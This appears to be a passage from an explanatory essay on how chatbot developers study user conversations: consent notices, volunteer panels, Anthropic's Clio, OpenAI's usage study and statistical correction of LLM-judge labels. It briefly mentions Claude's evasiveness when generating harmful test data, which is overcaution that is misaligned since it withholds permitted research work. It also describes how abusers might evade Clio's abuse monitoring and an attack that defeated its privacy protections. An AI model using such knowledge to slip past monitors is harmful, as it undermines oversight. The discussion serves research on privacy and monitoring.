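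Telling users doesn't seem to have made WildChat unusually tame. Users didn't need an account, and the dataset's creators warn that this anonymity may have attracted people who wanted to write things they would avoid writing under an account. They also think many users were developers or others who work in technology, because the service was hosted on Hugging Face. WildChat may therefore contain more offensive content than ordinary ChatGPT traffic, and fewer questions from people with no interest in computers. Someone who promises anonymity and asks for consent may get franker data on some subjects than a company that does neither.

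*Safety Nudges* (Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues, 2026) describes WildChat conversations as "organic". They are organic in that people wrote them for their own purposes and not as test prompts, but that doesn't make them representative of private conversations. Researchers can use WildChat to find examples of what people do with chatbots, but not to estimate how common those uses are on ChatGPT.

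Conversations that people share through public links have a different bias. *Chatbot Confessions* (2026) analyses 102,627 shared conversations with ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini that search engines had indexed. Users can decide to share a conversation after finishing it, so they may have written more freely than someone who agreed to publication beforehand. But people usually share a conversation because it is useful, funny or strange, so dull exchanges and painful secrets are probably rare among shared links.

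### Does a quiet notice give better data?

A developer might conclude that it should mention human review as quietly as the law allows, because users who don't know about it have no reason to opt out or hold back. Reviewers would then see more honest conversations, which the developer could use to build a more helpful and safer chatbot.

This argument is partly sound, because people do seem more guarded when they believe a human is observing them. Nobody has measured how much this affects ordinary chatbot use. Cox reported that some ChatGPT users asked for confidentiality, and those users were probably not thinking about contractors reading their messages.

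People are unlikely to withhold routine requests when told that someone may read them, so candour matters little for checking the tone of the replies. It matters more for conversations about abuse, illness or suicide, where users also have the strongest reasons to object to someone reading what they wrote.

A more serious problem is that a quiet notice improves the sample only through users who would have acted differently if they had known about the review. It adds the conversations they would have withdrawn and the details they would have left out. The more the data improves, the more users the developer must have kept from making a choice they cared about.

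Users seem to care about that choice. In Tran and colleagues' survey, *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), people's views on sharing chatbot data depended mainly on conditions such as whether the user had consented and whether the data was anonymous. Hiding usernames from reviewers addresses part of the concern about anonymity but not the one about consent.

A better defence comes from medicine, where Ontario later allowed the stroke registry to collect data without individual consent because requiring consent had made the data very unrepresentative. Many people would accept that decision, but the registry made its case in public, and the law set conditions on its use of the data. A developer that relies on an obscure help page has decided for itself that its need for data outweighs users' objections, and it gains commercially from that decision.

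A quiet notice also works only until somebody exposes the practice. Users may then leave the sampling frame in large numbers, as NHS patients did in 2021, and those with the most sensitive conversations have the most reason to leave. The developer could lose data on the subjects where it most needs to improve, and comparisons with earlier months would become unreliable. In 2019 the makers of voice assistants also had to suspend or restrict their review programmes. The damage may fade, as Preibusch's study suggests, but a prominent notice from the start would avoid the sudden break in the data.

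An inconspicuous notice probably makes the sampled conversations somewhat franker for a while, but it disadvantages the users most likely to object. For most review aimed at improvement, the gain is too small to justify this. A developer that needs conversations about sensitive subjects has more honest ways to get them.

### Paying volunteers

A developer can pay people to let researchers read their everyday conversations. Elangovan and colleagues did this to test a browser tool that warns users about possible problems in a chatbot's replies, such as flattery or invented facts. Volunteers used ChatGPT or Claude as usual for two weeks while the tool recorded their conversations. It analysed the replies silently in the first week and showed its warnings in the second.

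The volunteers knew exactly what they were agreeing to, but of the 419 people who started the eligibility survey, only 134 qualified and 45 completed the study. All 45 had said they used chatbots for at least an hour a day. The panel therefore provides little evidence about occasional users or people who would never accept such monitoring.

The researchers recorded 6,674 replies and paid each volunteer up to $100 for the two weeks, which comes to at most about 67 cents per reply for the final group. A developer could afford that. Volunteers can also tell reviewers things they would otherwise have to guess, such as whether the advice worked.

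Participants said the warnings made them more aware of chatbots' faults, but the researchers found little clear change in how they behaved. The participants knew in both weeks that the tool was recording them, so the comparison can't show how recording itself affected what they wrote, or whether a notice about reviewers would also have little effect.

### Asking after the conversation

A developer could instead choose finished conversations at random and ask each user for permission to have a reviewer read theirs. The user would know exactly what the reviewer would see, and the request couldn't have influenced the conversation because it came afterward.

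Asking users for permission after a conversation ends reduces reactivity but can increase selection bias. Suppose 60% of users agree, and a sensitive topic comes up in 2% of their conversations. Without assumptions about the other 40%, the rate across all users could be anywhere from 1.2% to 41.2%. The developer would know how many people refused, and could compare the length and language of their conversations with those of users who agreed. It should also ask each user only rarely, because anyone who has seen the question may write the next conversation with a reviewer in mind.

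More people might agree if they could remove a few details first. In *Disclose with Care*, Li, Xiao and Li (2026) tested this with 188 people who answered a chatbot's questions about using AI in job interviews. Some couldn't edit their answers, some could edit them freely, and some also received suggestions from software that highlighted names, dates and other identifying details.

The suggestions significantly reduced the personal information in the transcripts, without making the answers noticeably less relevant or clear. Free editing worked less well, and some people used it to add new personal details. The participants had agreed to a research interview and knew beforehand that they could edit the transcript, so the study doesn't show how many chatbot users would share a private conversation if they could edit it first. A developer could find out by offering the editing tool to a random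 half of the people it asks and comparing how many in each half agree.

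## Can developers learn the same things without people reading conversations?

Every method described so far ends with a person reading what a user wrote. Since 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI have also published large studies of their own traffic in which a language model read the conversations and researchers worked mainly from labels and totals. This avoids most of the intrusion on users, but the labels may be wrong.

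### How Clio turns conversations into totals

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) describe Clio, a system Anthropic built to study how people use its chatbot, Claude. Suppose the woman who asked whether she could drink while taking a medicine had asked Claude, and Clio had included her conversation in a random sample of a million.

A small Claude model first reads the conversation and answers a set question about it, such as what the user wanted overall. Its instructions limit the answer to two sentences and forbid names, places and other proper nouns. For example, if a user asked about drinking alcohol with a particular brand of painkiller, the summary should leave out the brand and might read "The user asked whether alcohol is safe with a medicine".

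Other software converts each summary into an embedding, a list of 768 numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the lists into *k* groups. It starts with *k* centres, assigns every summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats these last two steps until the groups stop changing. Anthropic keeps *k* secret because abusers could use it to work out how much they could send without forming a visible group.

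Clio drops groups with too few conversations or accounts. A larger Claude model reads 50 summaries from each remaining group and 50 similar ones from outside it, then writes a title and a short description. Another model check removes groups whose descriptions contain private information, and Claude arranges the rest under broader headings. Staff see only descriptions and counts. The woman's question might add one to the count for a group called "Answer questions about medicines".

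Tamkin and colleagues estimate that 100,000 conversations cost $48.81 to process, roughly what a Project Lily reviewer earns in an hour.

### How Anthropic tested it

To check the summaries' accuracy, Anthropic had people read 200 real conversations, half sampled at random and half drawn from those its safety software had flagged. The summaries were accurate for 93% of the random conversations and 98% of the flagged ones. Most errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the summary left some topics out. Because the random sample had only 100 conversations, the true accuracy for ordinary traffic could be from about 86% to 97%. The team also checked the groups and found that, on average, about 3% of the conversations in a group didn't clearly belong there.

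A larger test used 19,476 conversations that Claude invented on 20 known topics. Clio put 94% of them under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing, and its accuracy was above 92% in each of 15 languages. On invented conversations about harmful subjects, its accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues blame this partly on Claude's evasiveness, which may also have made the invented conversations worse. Invented conversations are probably tidier than real ones, so the test on 200 real conversations is better evidence, even though it is smaller.

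To measure privacy, the team had a language model grade how easily a reader could identify someone from a piece of text. About 10% of 5,000 raw conversations contained details that could identify a person, a small group or an organisation. After the summary step, the figure was about 1.5%, and the grader flagged no such details in the final group descriptions. It had graded 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly, though their private details were fictional.

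Outside tests have given mixed results. In 2026 a team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from group descriptions and failed, although it linked one group to a popular open-source project. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes an attack that defeated the protections in up to 65% of cases on a local copy of Clio with invented medical chats. Anthropic considers this kind of attack impractical on its live traffic.

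These protections apply when Anthropic studies general usage. Employees get no access to raw conversations for that purpose, according to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*. When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it turns off the minimum group size and the final privacy check. A small number of authorised staff can then trace results to accounts and read flagged conversations.

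### What Clio finds and misses

In one safety run, Clio found a large group of conversations from many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff investigated and concluded that someone was coordinating the accounts. A reviewer who read one of these conversations in a random sample would probably have marked it harmless and missed the pattern that Clio found.

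Clio also exposed faults in Anthropic's safety classifiers. Claude scored a random sample of 500,000 conversations for how concerning they were, and the team compared these scores with the classifiers' flags for each group of conversations. The classifiers often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They also wrongly flagged CVs and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters. But the team treated Claude's scores as correct, so the comparison would have missed any harm that both Claude and the classifiers overlooked.

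Clio is a poor tool for rare events. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it can't pick out a single case of extreme misuse or prove that some behaviour is absent. It would probably miss the Ash user's private code of shapes and colours. The summary might describe a chat about colours, and even if the summary mentioned the code, no group would form around it if nobody else used it. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum group size substantially in future studies by outside researchers, which will give users more privacy but hide more rare behaviour.

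The set question also limits what anyone can learn. If Claude had given the woman wrong advice about her medicine, the summary made in the first step would record what she asked but not the mistake. Anthropic could add a question about accuracy, but the model answering it might make the same mistake as the model that advised her.

### Opening the system to outside researchers

Anthropic has since renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights". Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot with groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group wrote its own questions and received totals from about 250,000 conversations. The Stanford group found, for example, that in over half of the conversations people delegated consequential work to Claude, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo.

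The results depend heavily on how researchers word their questions, and Anthropic concedes that errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the conversations. Its own staff deal with this by revising a question many times over several weeks. The outside groups couldn't do that because each new set of results needed a privacy review. Instead, they tested their questions on WildChat, the public dataset, where they could compare the answers with the text. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, which is less casual and less creative. Anthropic withheld all the results for one of Oxford's questions because it strongly suspected that the prompt was badly phrased.

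Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains how such errors arise. If Claude is asked what went wrong in each conversation and has no option to answer "nothing", it will name a problem every time. Group descriptions can then exaggerate the problem, so that ordinary legal guidance becomes "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic therefore warns against using these groups to estimate how common a harm is, and recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories instead.

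The appendix also points out that Clio's published accuracy figures cover only conversation topics, not judgements about Claude's behaviour or users' emotions. This affects the Oxford group's early finding that users tend to push back when Claude refuses or disagrees, because Claude labelled both sides of each conversation and its labelling habits could account for some of the pattern. METR had a firmer check on Claude's estimates of how long coding tasks would take without AI. It compared them with known completion times from an earlier study of developers, and the two were correlated.

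### How OpenAI classified a million messages

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI's best-known study of this kind, sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. After OpenAI's Privacy Filter removed personal details, a language model used fixed categories to label each message by topic, what the user wanted and whether it seemed to be for paid work. The model also received up to ten earlier messages, since a request such as "10 more" is unclear on its own. The researchers analysed the labels without seeing the text.

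They estimated that 73% of messages in June 2025 were unrelated to work. Over the whole period, 1.9% of messages concerned relationships and personal reflection, far less than some accounts of chatbot use had suggested.

The study left out business and education accounts, people who had opted out of training, users who gave their age as under 18, anyone not logged in, deleted conversations, and closed or banned accounts. Some of these exclusions probably affect the 1.9% figure, since people may be more likely to delete a conversation about their marriage than one about a spreadsheet, and teenagers may use ChatGPT differently from adults. Leaving out banned accounts also makes the study a poor guide to misuse. Using software to read the conversations didn't remove the selection bias, because OpenAI respected the opt-out even for machine labelling.

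Chatterji and colleagues checked the labels against human judgements of WildChat conversations and found a high correlation. A commentary on the blog Thoughtful Technologist, also titled *How People Use ChatGPT*, says the check used 149 conversations and that the human labellers often disagreed with one another. If that number is right, and 1.9% of those conversations concerned relationships, the check would have included about three of them, too few to show much about how well the model recognises that category.

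With a million messages, the sampling error on the 1.9% is only about 0.03 percentage points. But if the model wrongly put one in 100 other messages into the category, more than half of the 1.9% would be mistakes. WildChat may not reveal such mistakes, as Anthropic's partners found with their own questions.

### How often LLM judges agree with people

Checks on a company's own traffic are more convincing than checks on public data. Daepp and Slaughter (2026), in *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide*, ran such a check on real conversations from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, after software had removed personal details. Two people labelled 756 conversations by purpose, such as schooling, paid work or leisure, without seeing the model's labels. They agreed with each other on 69.8% of the conversations, and the model agreed with one of them on 73.8%. For this task, the model agreed with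 a person about as often as a second person did.

The model was much more accurate when it first read several of a user's conversations and wrote a summary of that person. This also reduced the user's privacy, much as the memories summaries shown to Lily's reviewers do.

| Study | Conversations | Judgement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamkin and colleagues | 200 from Claude, half of them flagged | How concerning, from 1 to 5 | Rank correlation of 0.84 |
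| Daepp and Slaughter | 756 from Bing Copilot | Purpose | Kappa of 0.74 against human consensus |
| Chatterji and colleagues | WildChat, not ChatGPT's own traffic | Work, topic, intent and others | High correlation, by their account |
| Stamatis and colleagues | 600 from Ash | Suicidal or self-harm content | Flagged all six true cases and five others |

The results aren't directly comparable. A rank correlation of 0.84 means the model and the readers ranked conversations similarly by how concerning they were, but they could still disagree about which ones were concerning at all. Half of those conversations had already triggered Anthropic's safety software, and a set with many clear extremes is easier to rank than a set of mostly harmless chats.

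Together, the four checks are fairly good evidence that a model can sort ordinary conversations by subject or purpose about as well as a person. The evidence on rare dangers is thin, since it includes only six true cases from Ash. None of the checks tested whether a model can tell when a reply is factually wrong or shows poor judgment, which is much of an improvement reviewer's job.

### Correcting the machine's count

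A developer can use imperfect machine labels without trusting them. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to combine many machine labels with a few human ones. The machine labels every conversation, people label a small random subset, and the average difference between the two sets of labels corrects the machine's total. *PERRY* (2025) gives the formula for an average:

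estimate = (1/*N*) × Σ *f*(*X<sub>j</sub>*) + (1/*n*) × Σ (*Y<sub>i</sub>* − *f*(*X<sub>i</sub>*))

Here *N* is the number of conversations the machine labels, and *n* is the number people read. The machine's label for a conversation, *f*(*X*), is 1 if it marks the reply as bad and 0 if not. *Y* is the human label for the same conversation.

Suppose an LLM judge labels a million conversations and marks 5.4% of the replies as bad. Reviewers read a random 1,000 of those conversations without seeing the judge's labels.

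| | Reviewers say bad | Reviewers say fine |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge says bad** | 30 | 20 |
| **Judge says fine** | 10 | 940 |

In the subset, the judge marked 50 replies as bad (5.0%) and the reviewers marked 40 (4.0%). The judge's rate was therefore one point too high, and the corrected estimate is:

5.4% + (4.0% − 5.0%) = 4.4%

The reviewers' labels alone would have given an estimate of 4.0%. The combined estimate is higher because the subset happened to contain a slightly smaller share of replies that the judge rated poorly than the traffic as a whole.

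The 95% margin of error is about 1.1 points, compared with 1.2 for the human labels alone. This small gain is equivalent to reading about 1,280 conversations instead of 1,000. If the judge had made only five errors of each kind, the margin would have been about 0.6 points, and people would have had to read about 3,800 conversations to match it without the judge.

The method gives a valid interval however bad the judge is, but a bad judge makes the interval wide. If the judge had caught only ten of the 40 bad replies and wrongly marked 60 good ones as bad, the margin would have been about 1.9 points, and the developer would have done better to ignore the judge's labels. *PPI++* (2023) fixes this by giving poor machine labels less weight, here about a tenth of full weight.

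Rare failures are harder to estimate this way. In the earlier example of 100 failures in a million conversations, the classifier caught 80 and raised about 5,000 false alarms. With 1,000 random conversations for the correction, the original method would have a standard error of about 2,200 failures, compared with 316 for random reading alone. False alarms so outnumber failures that a few more or fewer in the subset would greatly change the estimate. The stratified sample described earlier works much better.

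### Why the subset has to be random

As with any flagged queue, reviewers who read only a subset of flagged replies would miss the bad ones that the judge had passed, which here were ten of 950. They would confirm 60% of the flagged replies, and the developer would estimate a rate of 3.2% (60% of 5.4%), which leaves out the missed replies. A stratified random subset would also work if the developer weighted it.

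Public conversations can't supply the correction either, unless the judge makes the same errors on them as on the developer's own traffic. Suppose the judge misses ten bad replies per 1,000 in WildChat but 20 per 1,000 in the developer's traffic, with the same number of false alarms. A correction based on WildChat would leave the estimate one percentage point too low. The developer would need to read its own users' conversations to discover the error.

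The formula also treats the reviewers' labels as correct, so any mistake they share carries straight into the corrected rate.

### How much reading software can replace

Software can replace nearly all human reading when a developer wants to know what people use a chatbot for. It covers far more conversations at very little cost, and it is better at finding patterns spread across many accounts. Few people would mind a model counting how often they ask for recipes. A developer that has contractors read thousands of chats just to learn which topics are popular intrudes on its users for little benefit.

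Automated analysis is a weaker substitute for human reading when developers want to judge the quality of replies. A model asked whether a reply was too flattering will return only a label for flattery, while a person reading the same reply may notice that it also recommends twice the safe dose of a drug. Clio partly makes up for this by grouping conversations without needing topics named in advance, but someone still has to write the question that each summary answers.

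Reading 1,000 conversations out of a million exposes 0.1% of them to a person, and the developer can use the same 1,000 to correct several machine counts. But it needs a new set whenever it changes the judge, the wording of a question or the chatbot, because any of these changes can alter the errors measured in the last set.
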